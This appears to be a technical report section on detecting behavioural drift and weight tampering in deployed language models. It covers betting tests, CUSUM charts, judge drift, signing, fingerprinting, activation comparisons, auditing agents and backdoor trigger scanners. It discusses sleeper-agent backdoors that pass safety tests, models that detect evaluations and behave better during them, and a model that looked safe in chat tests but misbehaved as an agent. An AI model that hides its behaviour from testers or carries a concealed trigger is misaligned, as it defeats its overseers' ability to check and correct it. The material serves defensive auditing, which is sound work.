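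The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but ten answers to the same question tend to resemble one another. Kaplan tested each question in six paraphrases and found that the similarity among answers multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. In the worst case, the test would need more than 11,000 answers instead of 3,800. Some earlier studies of harmful fine-tuning relied on eight questions, and even thousands of replies show only how the model handles those eight. Sending the same questions to both versions helps, because an unusually provocative question then affects both scores.

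When a test finds no change, the operator should also report how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan's 30 questions on self-interest could usually detect a drift of about 3 points in a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time, but in models that gave it less often, the drift had to reach 6.5 to 11 points. With his 35 harmful requests, which had no paraphrases, it had to reach 11 to 23 points. An operator who tests a few dozen dangerous requests and finds no significant change in refusals therefore has very little evidence that refusals haven't changed.

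### Why repeated checks mislead

This calculation covers a single comparison. If an operator runs an independent test every day at a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or 79%, even if the behaviour has not changed.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, used simulated streams of about 240 scores each to measure how often repeated testing raises false alarms. Each time a new score arrived, a standard test compared the most recent scores with the baseline at the 5% level. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams with no change. In streams with a change, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change, and an operator might have mistaken these for quick detection.

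One remedy is to divide the false alarm rate by the number of tests. Thirty daily tests at 0.17% each have a combined false alarm rate of about 5%. But each test then needs roughly twice as many answers to keep the same detection rate, and the operator must decide in advance when monitoring will end. A deployed system may run for years, and an investigator may want to check the results after every answer.

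### Testing by betting

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, describes a test for whether a model's behaviour has changed. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets, prompt by prompt, that the current model's scores differ from the baseline model's. If the scores have the same distribution, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, so a large gain is evidence of a change.

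The test works as follows:

1. The tester chooses a false alarm rate *α* and a tolerance *ε*, and sets the wealth *W*<sub>0</sub> to 1.
2. The tester sends the next prompt to both models and scores the answers. The baseline's score is *b<sub>t</sub>* and the current model's is *b′<sub>t</sub>*.
3. A betting function *φ*, which is a small neural network trained on the earlier scores, converts each score into a number between −½ and ½. Its training rewards it for giving higher numbers to the baseline's scores than to the current model's.
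4. The tester updates the wealth:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}\times\frac{1+\phi_{t-1}(b_t)-\phi_{t-1}(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

5. If the wealth has reached 1/*α*, the tester reports a change and stops. Otherwise the tester retrains *φ* with the new scores included and sends another prompt.

The subscript in *φ*<sub>*t*−1</sub> is essential because it means that the tester places each bet before seeing the scores that decide it. If the two models behave alike and *ε* is zero, *φ*(*b<sub>t</sub>*) and *φ*(*b′<sub>t</sub>*) have the same average, so each bet multiplies the wealth by 1 on average. The wealth is then a running product of e-values, like the one in Stability Monitor. By Ville's inequality, its chance of ever reaching 1/*α* is at most *α*, so the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate is 20.

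Suppose the current model has become more toxic, and *φ* has learned to assign 0.15 to clean answers and −0.15 to toxic ones. Whenever the baseline gives a clean answer and the current model a toxic one, the wealth is multiplied by 1 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 1.3. If this happened on every prompt, the wealth would be 17.9 after 11 prompts and 23.3 after 12, so the alarm would come at the 12th prompt. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% would raise the threshold to 100 but delay the alarm only to the 18th prompt.

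In practice, the current model sometimes gives the cleaner answer, and the wealth is then multiplied by 0.7. If the bet wins on 80% of prompts and loses on the rest, the wealth typically takes about 22 prompts to reach 20. If it wins and loses equally often, the wealth shrinks, because a win and a loss together multiply it by 1.3 × 0.7, or 0.91.

The tolerance *ε* stops the test from reacting to changes too small to matter. The size of a change is the largest average difference between *φ*(*b*) and *φ*(*b′*) that any permitted betting function could achieve. If this is no more than *ε*, each prompt multiplies the wealth by at most (1 + *ε*)/*e<sup>ε</sup>* on average, which is never above 1, so the guarantee still holds. In the example, a tolerance of 0.05 reduces each factor from 1.3 to about 1.24, so the alarm comes at the 15th prompt.

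The procedure assumes the baseline model is still available. If the provider has withdrawn it, a tester can use stored answers to the same prompts, but can use each answer only once, because the betting function must not bet on a score it has already been trained on. An auditor who expects to monitor a system for years therefore needs a large store of baseline answers.

### The toxicity and translation experiments

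Richter and colleagues first tested Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on up to 50,000 harmful answers to remove its safety training, and saved ten versions along the way. They tested each altered version 48 times with no tolerance and a 5% false alarm rate, using up to 2,000 prompts per test. The prompts came from a public collection designed to provoke toxic text, and Perspective API scored the replies. For Llama 3, even the versions closest to the original set off the alarm almost 80% of the time, and more heavily altered versions did so after fewer prompts.

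To measure false alarms, the researchers compared each original model with itself 24 times, using up to 4,000 prompts. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%, which means at most one false alarm per model. With so few trials, the experiment is only a rough check on the mathematical guarantee.

They then played the role of an auditor checking whether unrelated training had made a certified model more toxic. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on five random groups of ordinary tasks, which raised its average toxicity. Surprisingly, the most toxic version had been trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences. It was more toxic than a version of Llama 3 deliberately trained to refuse less.

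Choosing the tolerance was harder than running the test. Richter and colleagues measured how much Llama 3's toxicity scores changed when they altered only settings such as the temperature, and used this distance, 0.0038, as the strictest tolerance. At that tolerance, the test flagged all five fine-tuned versions in every one of 24 runs. As the tolerance approached a version's actual distance from the original, the detection rate fell, as expected. However, the estimated distances kept growing as the researchers used more data, so a tolerance of 0.0038 has no fixed meaning outside this set-up. Auditors would need to derive their own tolerance from a change that everybody agrees is harmless.

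For translation, the researchers measured how much Llama 3's scores changed when they added a few worked examples to the prompt, and used that difference as the tolerance. They then replaced Llama 3 with Aya 23, a model built for many languages. The average translation score rose from 0.17 to 0.30, and nearly all of the 32 tests detected the change within 100 prompts. This was an easy case because the whole model had changed. The test also raises an alarm when scores improve, so someone still has to check whether they rose or fell.

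Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test is not designed to find backdoors, which affect too few prompts. It also needs a scoring function, and nobody has a reliable one for behaviours such as deception.

A long period without drift can also slow the test down. With a tolerance of 0.0038 and no change in behaviour, 1,000 prompts reduce the wealth from 1 to about 0.02. If drift begins then, the wealth has to grow by a factor of about 900 to reach the threshold, rather than 20. A tester can avoid this by resetting the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but this weakens the guarantee. A threshold of 20 would then ensure only that false alarms come at least 20 prompts apart on average, so the tester would need a much higher threshold.

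Even without resets, such caution slows detection somewhat. *What Changed?* (2026) reports that a betting test raised no false alarms on its benchmark but took 20% longer to detect changes.

### Catching slow drift

Operators often compare today's behaviour with last week's, which works for sudden changes but can miss slow ones. Suppose a chatbot answers 500 reference prompts a day and flatters the user in 5% of its answers, and this share rises by 0.1 percentage points every day. The average of the previous seven days roughly equals the share four days ago, so today's share is only about 0.4 points above it, which is less than the 1 point or so that the daily figure varies by chance. Five months later, the chatbot flatters the user in 20% of its answers, but the gap is still about 0.4 points because the seven-day average has risen too.

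A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart with a fixed baseline adds up small differences until they become visible. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the monitoring of language models as a case of this older problem of detecting a change in a sequence, and cites a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page, who invented the chart. The formula is

$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+x_t-\mu_0-k),$$

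where *x<sub>t</sub>* is the day's measurement, *μ*<sub>0</sub> is the baseline average and *C*<sub>0</sub> is zero. The allowance *k* is usually half the smallest shift worth catching, and it keeps chance variation from accumulating. The chart raises an alarm when *C<sub>t</sub>* exceeds a threshold *h*. To detect a fall, such as a drop in refusals, the tester replaces *x<sub>t</sub>* − *μ*<sub>0</sub> with *μ*<sub>0</sub> − *x<sub>t</sub>*.

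For the flattering chatbot, *μ*<sub>0</sub> is 5%, and reasonable settings are *k* = 0.5 points and *h* = 5 points. The table leaves out chance variation.

| Day | Share of flattering answers | Sum with the fixed baseline | Sum with the seven-day rolling baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.0% | 1.5 | 0 |
| 15 | 6.5% | 5.5 (alarm) | 0 |
| 150 | 20.0% | (alarm already raised) | 0 |

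With the rolling baseline, each day adds 0.4 and subtracts 0.5, so the sum stays at zero. In practice, random variation would make the alarm on the fixed chart come a few days earlier or later. If nothing changes and the daily figures follow a normal distribution, these settings produce a false alarm about once every two and a half years.

Comparison with a fixed baseline can miss faults that the recorded version already had, such as the excessive flattery of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. The baseline also goes out of date when the developer changes the system on purpose, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* notes that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for agents that learn while in use. After an authorised update, the operator can approve a new baseline and record the decision, but still compare the system with the original version from time to time, because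 ten updates that each add half a point of flattery might all pass individually.

Settings tuned on one model may also fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned CUSUM rules on conversations with GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model had 18 conversations with deliberate drift, and the rules detected it in six of Llama's and one of Gemma's. In another part of the study, where the conversation history simply accumulated, performance began to decline at the first turn, which left no healthy period to use as a baseline. An operator should tune the chart on the system it will monitor, using data collected before deployment.

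CUSUM and betting tests can also be combined. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes CUSUM procedures built from the kind of wealth process that Richter and colleagues use.

### When the scorer changes

All these methods depend on the same answer getting the same score today as it did when the tester recorded the baseline. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) showed that scores can change. It rescored texts that language models had already written for HELM, a public benchmark, using the version of Perspective API in use in April 2023. The ranking of the models by toxicity changed, even though the texts were the same.

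The scoring service may also shut down. Perspective API, for example, will close after 31 December 2026, and its operators are offering no direct help with moving to another service. Anyone who has kept only its scores, and not the texts, will then be unable to compare new measurements with their baseline.

The simplest protection is to score the stored answers again alongside the new ones, so that most of the scorer's errors cancel. Kaplan argues that this lets a judge detect drift even in a model more capable than itself. The argument fails if the judge cannot detect the change, or if a new writing style affects the judge's accuracy. For example, a judge that scores politeness as flattery would report more flattery after an update that only made the model more polite.

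A continuous monitor cannot keep scoring every old answer again. Li proposes a cheaper check, which uses a fixed set of answers that people have already graded:

1. Before monitoring begins, the tester sets aside 200 graded answers, called anchors, and measures the average gap between the judge's grades and the human ones.
2. After every five new items, the judge also grades one randomly chosen anchor.
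3. A betting test monitors the gap between the judge's grade and the human one. Since neither the anchors nor the human grades ever change, a shift in the gap means that the judge has changed.
4. A separate betting test monitors the grades of the system's new answers. If it raises an alarm and the anchor test does not do so before it or within a set waiting period, the tester concludes that the system has changed.

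Li tried this on summaries and on an assistant's answers. Replacing the judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most grades by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The anchors revealed the change in all 60 runs on the assistant's answers and in 50 of 60 on the summaries, typically after about 500 new items. A method related to the CUSUM chart, applied to the same anchor grades, detected it in only 8% of runs on the assistant's answers and 40% on the summaries.

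A stricter judge is harder to identify as the cause, because its lower grades look like a worse product. When Li told the original judge to be more severe, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the assistant's answers and in all 120 on the summaries. The method needs enough anchors to do this. In a simulation with 50 anchors and only one check every 20 items, it wrongly attributed a change in the judge to the system in 48 of 60 runs, because the main alarm went off long before the anchor test had enough evidence.

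If the judge and the system change at about the same time, the method attributes the shift to the judge alone and misses the change in the system. The tester therefore has to repair the judge and regrade the recent answers before concluding that the system has not changed. The evidence comes from one researcher's simulations, although the changes to the judge were real.

### When the test conditions hide the drift

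Even a perfect scorer will miss drift that does not appear during the test. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason step by step before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. With reasoning off, the copy trained on 75% harmful answers scored 30 points lower on self-interest than the copy trained only on correct ones. With reasoning on, it scored only 1.2 points lower, which was within the noise.

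Very little reasoning was enough to hide the change. In a separate run at the same 75% level, the drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points with at most 256 tokens of reasoning. Kaplan does not know why this happens, and larger models may behave differently. But operators sometimes shorten reasoning to save time and money, as Anthropic did in Claude Code in March 2026. A model that passed its tests at the old setting could then start behaving badly without any new change to its weights. The safest approach is to test a reasoning model with reasoning on and off, and to record the setting with each score.

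Models may also act differently because they detect a test. Kaplan cites Needham and colleagues (2025), who found that language models often detect when they are being evaluated. He also cites a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to have detected the evaluation.

A drift test could be much less sensitive if the model recognises some prompts as tests. Suppose it recognises 80% of the reference prompts and always behaves well on those. If its refusal rate in real use falls by 10 percentage points, its refusal rate in the test falls by only 2, and detecting a change one fifth the size takes roughly 25 times as many answers. The test could also show a change that users don't see, because a new version may score better just by being better at spotting tests.

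It is unclear how often models behave differently because they recognise a test. Kaplan reports that Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do so, which shows that the problem is possible. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested have little effect on what they do. Kaplan's own results are consistent with this. Two judges rated his questions 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests, but the model drifted just as much on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others. The model mentioned being tested most often, on 75% of questions, after reading a long series of harmful examples, and its behaviour did not shift at all in that condition.

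This is reassuring about accidental drift, but much less so about a model that hides its behaviour on purpose, which Kaplan did not test. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. Ordinary safety training can also make a model behave better in tests than elsewhere, even if it doesn't recognise them. In a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, a model that had learned to cheat in its training had also become harmful in other ways. Further training on chat-style prompts made it look safe in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

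Reference prompts should resemble the system's real work, including its tools and its usual system prompt, and some should come from real requests with the personal details removed. The tester can also apply the same scoring function to a sample of live conversations. If flattery is rising in the live conversations but not in the reference tests, the model may be treating the tests differently, or users may have started asking for different things.

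## Detecting tampering with a model's weights

Anyone who holds a model's weights can check the files directly for tampering instead of inferring it from the model's answers. If the approved files are sound, comparing the weights with them shows whether someone has tampered with the model. But if the tampering happened during training, the approved files already contain it, and every later copy will match them. An investigator then has to search the model for hidden behaviour, which is much harder.

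### Checking the files

An operator can compare the weight files' hashes with a list of approved ones, but an intruder who can replace the weights may also be able to replace a list stored next to them. To make such a change detectable, the developer can digitally sign the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who signed the list and that it has not changed since.

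The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a standard format for such signatures. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, released the software in April 2025, and two months later Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, described the format. It works as follows:

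1. The signing program hashes every file that belongs to the model, such as the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer.
2. It lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the whole manifest with the developer's private key.
3. It saves the signature separately, which leaves the model's own files untouched.
4. Before using the model, the operator's software hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature.

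The operator also has to specify whose signature to expect, because an intruder can sign a tampered model with a key of their own.

A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since the developer signed them. If someone poisoned the training data before that, the developer has signed a poisoned model. Google (2025) hopes to extend signing to datasets. An investigator could then identify exactly which data the developer used, although the signature would not show that the data were clean.

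Model files can also contain ordinary malicious code that runs when a server loads them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends conventional malware scanning for this and treats behaviour hidden in the weights as a separate problem.

The model that answers customers may also differ from the files the operator checked. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, notes that signing covers only stored files, and that no production system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a model version and its training data. A server might load different files, or it might load a small LoRA file on top of the approved weights, which changes the model's behaviour while every signed file stays intact. The check should therefore run each time a server loads the model, and should reject any file that the manifest doesn't list.

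Remote attestation lets an outsider confirm which software and weights a server has loaded. A security chip records hashes of both as the server loads them, then signs the hashes together with a random number that the outsider has just sent, so the server can't reuse an old report. The outsider compares the signed hashes with the approved ones. The outsider still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and know that customers' requests go to the attested server. Attestation would probably not have detected Anthropic's routing bug of August 2025, since the servers that received the misrouted requests may have been running the software that Anthropic had installed on them.

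### Checking the answers against a trusted copy

A tester with a trusted copy of the weights, but no access to the server, can recompute the answers that the server gives. The obstacle is randomness, and Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, removes most of it. Many servers choose a token by adding a random number *g<sub>i</sub>*, multiplied by the temperature *T*, to each token's score *z<sub>i</sub>* and taking the token with the highest total. These random numbers come from a formula that starts from a seed, so a tester who knows the seed can generate the same ones. If the server's token is *s*, the tester computes

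$$\delta=\max_i\,(z_i+Tg_i)-(z_s+Tg_s).$$

Suppose the highest total in the tester's copy is 4.2, for "Paris". If the server also produced "Paris", *δ* is zero. If it produced "Lyon", whose total is 4.1, *δ* is 0.1, which a rounding difference could explain. If it produced a token with a total of 1.0, *δ* is 3.2, which rounding is unlikely to explain. When the server is sound, over 98% of tokens match exactly. The tester caps the rare extreme values of *δ*, averages *δ* over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from servers known to be sound.

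The researchers tested Token-DiFR on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, and introduced the faults themselves. It detected weights stored in 4 bits rather than 16 with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, even when the AUC covered only false alarm rates up to 1%. Detecting compression of the model's stored record of earlier tokens took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. In the largest model, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was hard to distinguish from harmless differences between types of chip.

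The tester can process a complete answer in one pass, three to five times faster than a server can generate it. A cryptographic proof that the server ran the right model would give a stronger guarantee, but *DiFR* cites an estimate that preparing and proving one 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take 41 days. If the provider sends compressed activations with its answers, a variant called Activation-DiFR can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens.

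Unlike reference prompts, Token-DiFR lets a tester check real traffic, including requests nobody would have thought to test, though the experiments did not explore this use. If an intruder had added a backdoor after the developer approved the model, and the sample included a request that triggered it, the answer should differ sharply from the trusted copy's. This requires someone to keep the requests and the seeds. Without the seeds, the tester can use a simpler score that measures how unlikely each token was, but it needs five to ten times as many tokens to detect some faults, including quantisation. At temperature zero no seed is needed, so customers of companies that host open models can already use the method.

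Customers who don't have the weights need help from someone who does. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ESF*, have the model's owner prepare "fingerprints", prompts whose answers are unusually sensitive to changes in the weights. They define the sensitivity of a prompt *x* as

$$S(x)=\left\lVert\frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W}\right\rVert,$$

which measures how much the output *f* moves when the weights *W* change slightly. Maximising this directly is slow for a large model. Bai and colleagues argue that it rises with the size of the activations in the next-to-last layer, so they adjust the prompt to make those activations as large as possible. The owner then records the 50 likeliest first tokens of the answer. If a customer sends the prompt and gets a first token outside that set, the test reports tampering.

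Bai and colleagues fine-tuned, backdoored and compressed five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. One fingerprint detected as few as 43.4% of the changes of a given type, but five together detected at least 99.2% of every type. Five independent fingerprints that each detected 43.4% of changes would together detect only 94%. The five tested did better because the researchers chose prompts that differed as much as possible from one another. The test detected the backdoored models without using the trigger, because the fine-tuning that installed the backdoor had also changed the models' answers to other prompts.

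The test raised no false alarms when the model sampled from its top 50 tokens or fewer. When it sampled from the top 100, the paper gives false alarm rates of 11.2% with one fingerprint and 2.8% with five. These two figures may have been swapped, because a test that reports tampering when any fingerprint fails should raise more false alarms with five fingerprints than with one. The fingerprints also look like gibberish, which makes them easy to recognise. In one trial, a more natural-looking set of five detected 93.4% of changes.

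### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Every method described so far needs a clean version of the model for comparison. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger may not have one, and would normally test the model's behaviour instead. These tests miss a backdoor because its trigger is not in the test prompts. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three words, each chosen at random from 10,000 common ones. There are a trillion possible sequences, and a test set of 100,000 words contains at most 100,000 of them, so its chance of including the trigger is about one in ten million.

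A backdoor's trigger can be an ordinary detail, such as the year. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gave 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such a cue looks harmless and that the model can pass a standard safety evaluation. A tester in 2023 would have had no particular reason to mention the following year. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoor, and training against examples of the bad behaviour could even teach a model to hide its trigger better.

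Those researchers controlled the whole fine-tuning process, but an attacker may need to control very little of the training data. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. The backdoor only made the models write nonsense, and more harmful behaviour might take more documents. Still, the result suggests that spot checks of training data are a weak defence. Someone who read 10,000 random documents from a collection of 100 million would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing any of the 250.

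### Side effects outside the tuned subject

Tampering without a trigger is easier to notice, and it sometimes changes behaviour it wasn't expected to affect. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on insecure code and found that the models also became harmful in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports.

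The model seems to learn something more general than the subject of its training data. In a control experiment, a model trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes did not become broadly harmful. This suggests that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code itself.

Questions far from the tuned subject can therefore reveal harmful fine-tuning. A bank that receives a model tuned to write loan letters should also ask it for medical advice and for its views on gaining power. Testers need to vary the questions and score them separately, because an average can hide a large change in one trait, as it did in Kaplan's preliminary run.

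But the absence of such side effects is weak evidence that a model is safe. The drift Kaplan reported nearly disappeared when the model reasoned before answering. Betley and colleagues also made a version that combined the insecure code with a trigger, and it passes general safety tests when the trigger is absent. Emergent misalignment does not prove tampering either, because a well-meaning developer can cause it with a badly chosen dataset.

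### Comparing activations

If the investigator has the weights from both before and after a suspected change, the activations may show what the new training was about. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give both versions the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. For each of the first five tokens, they take the activations *h* in the middle layer and compute the average difference:

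$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x)-h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\right)$$

Here *j* is the position of the token and *N* is the number of texts. The differences do not average out to noise, even though the web texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning.

The researchers interpret the average difference in two ways. They insert it into the model's calculations to see which tokens become likely, and they add it to the activations while the model generates text, which exaggerates the effect of the fine-tuning. One model had learned a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, and the ten most likely tokens under the first method included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers used the second method on a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

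Minder and colleagues measured how useful this is by asking GPT-5 to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had been trained to do. GPT-5 was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose when it had the activation results as when it could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters, and researchers had deliberately given all of them narrow training. Minder and colleagues suspect the traces come from overfitting to a narrow dataset, and warn that models with broader training may not show them.

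#### When the original is missing

An investigator who has only the suspect model can try to build a substitute for the original. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations resemble the suspect's. Those prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger for any hidden behaviour, so the substitute copies only the suspect's ordinary behaviour. The investigator then sends both models a larger set of prompts and examines the ones on which their activations differ most.

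The difference is also unusually large on prompts that merely resemble the trigger, which can help an investigator find the trigger itself. One test model had a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The difference between the models was 204 standard deviations above the level for ordinary prompts when a prompt set off the backdoor, and 3.7 above when a prompt came close.

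Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference and scored each ranking, with 1 meaning that the groups most closely related to the hidden behaviour all came first. For eight backdoored models, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The lowest score was for a copy of the sleeper agent whose trigger is an arbitrary string, which few natural prompts resemble. The researchers had manually added a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain such groups, but an investigator who doesn't know the trigger cannot be sure of that.

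#### Looking for a known trait

A persona vector measures how far a model has moved towards a particular trait, such as flattery. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the idea in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can extract the vector from a description of the trait in plain words. It collects answers that show the trait and answers that do not, and subtracts the average activations:

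$$v=\bar h_{\text{with trait}}-\bar h_{\text{without trait}}$$

The investigator can then run the old and new versions on the same prompts and measure how far the average activation has moved in the direction of *v*:

$$\text{shift}=\frac{v\cdot(\bar h_{\text{new}}-\bar h_{\text{old}})}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

For example, suppose the activations consisted of only two numbers, and *v* for flattery was (3, 4), which has length 5. If an update moved the average activation from (1, 2) to (1.5, 2.6), the shift would be (3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.6)/5 = 0.78. The investigator would compare this with the shifts caused by harmless updates. The investigator can also use this measurement to track a model's character during a conversation, where the weights do not change. In both cases, the investigator has to choose the traits beforehand, so the method could miss a change in a trait nobody had thought of.

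A similar calculation can detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) did this with linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the probes distinguished inputs that set off the backdoor from other inputs with an AUC above 0.99, even though the examples used to train the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

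The probe works only while the model is processing the trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring live traffic than to inspecting a model before release. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result comes from controlled sleeper-agent models and may not hold for other model families.

### Auditing agents

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models have the training data as well as the model from before and after fine-tuning. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave this material to an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The agent could read the dataset, question both models, run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests and write its own code. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

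The researchers tested the agent on 13 versions of OpenAI models that they had fine-tuned themselves, eight for harmful purposes and five for harmless ones. Each harmful dataset got past automatic content moderation because its individual examples looked innocent. Some contained harmful material written in a cipher. The agent could work out a cipher from the examples, ask a harmful question in it and decode the model's answer.

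With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the harmful jobs at a false alarm rate of 1%. Its performance depended heavily on what it could see:

| What the agent could use | Detection rate with no false alarms | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| The dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Both, plus a benchmark that it could adapt to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% |
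| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |

The 1% is only a rough estimate. The agent audited each model 20times, which gave 100 audits of harmless models, so 1% is a single false alarm. With a threshold strict enough to avoid that false alarm, the detection rate with all tools fell from 56.2% to 6.2%. Combining ten audits gave more stable results. With only the dataset and questions to the models, ten combined audits detected 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for one audit.

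Some of the false alarms reflected real problems. For instance, a model tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although nobody had intended that. But even if the true rate of false alarms were 1%, they would create a lot of work. If ten out of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs were malicious, the agent would catch about six and flag about 100 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

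The agent would be much less useful after a break-in, because an intruder does not leave the training data behind. When the agent could only question the two models, it detected almost nothing. An investigator could also give it the differences between the two models' activations, and Egler and colleagues expect that access to a model's internals would improve detection.

### Scanning for triggers

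A scanner tries to find a backdoor's trigger without being given the trigger or its effect. An older approach, trigger inversion, searches for text that makes a model give the same response to many unrelated prompts. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US intelligence research programme, scores each candidate by the share of harmless prompts on which it produces that response. Some of the backdoors in the report are harder to find because they activate only when one phrase appears in the system prompt and another in the user's message.

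Microsoft's 2026 scanner narrows the search by getting the model to reveal its own training data. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the paper behind it, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner works in three stages:

1. It prompts the model with the formatting markers that normally surround a chat message. The model often continues with fragments of the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger.
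2. The scanner picks out pieces of text that stand out in these fragments.
3. It adds each piece to ordinary prompts, scores the effect on the model and returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

The scoring relies on two effects of a trigger. The model's attention, which determines how much each token influences the next one, concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes much more predictable. This is usually measured by entropy, −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*, where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of each possible next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If a trigger gives one token a probability of 99% and another the remaining 1%, the entropy falls to 0.08 bits.

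The scanner does not need to recover the trigger exactly. Microsoft found that part of a trigger, or a garbled version, often sets off the backdoor, and in some models a single token is enough. If one word of the three-word trigger above were enough, the scanner would have to search only 10,000 words instead of a trillion sequences.

The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a closed model through an API. It does not need a clean original for comparison or any further training. Microsoft tested it on open models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, some clean and some with backdoors that its researchers had planted. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual rate of false alarms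 could still be as high as about 20%, which would be far too high for a website that hosts thousands of models.

Backdoors with more varied effects are harder to find. On six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all cases. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers that developers insert to prove ownership of a model, and that it has not been tested on models that handle images or sound. When Haselhorst and colleagues applied the scanner to a backdoor of their own, they found only weak signs that the model had memorised the poisoned examples. A scan that finds nothing therefore does not show that a model is free of backdoors, and Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

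### Planted changes and real ones

Researchers have tested these methods almost entirely on changes that they or their colleagues planted.

| Method | What the tester needs | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Signing and attestation | Approved hashes; for attestation, a security chip in the server | No detection trials; the guarantee is cryptographic |
| Token-DiFR | A trusted copy, the requests and answers, and usually the seed | Planted faults, plus a small case study of commercial hosts |
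| ESF | Fingerprints from the model's owner | Planted fine-tuning, backdoors and compression |
| Tests outside the tuned subject | Only the model's answers | Planted harmful fine-tuning |
| Activation differences | Weights from before and after | Planted narrow fine-tuning |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | The suspect's weights and a clean public model | Planted backdoors and other hidden behaviour; political censorship in released models |
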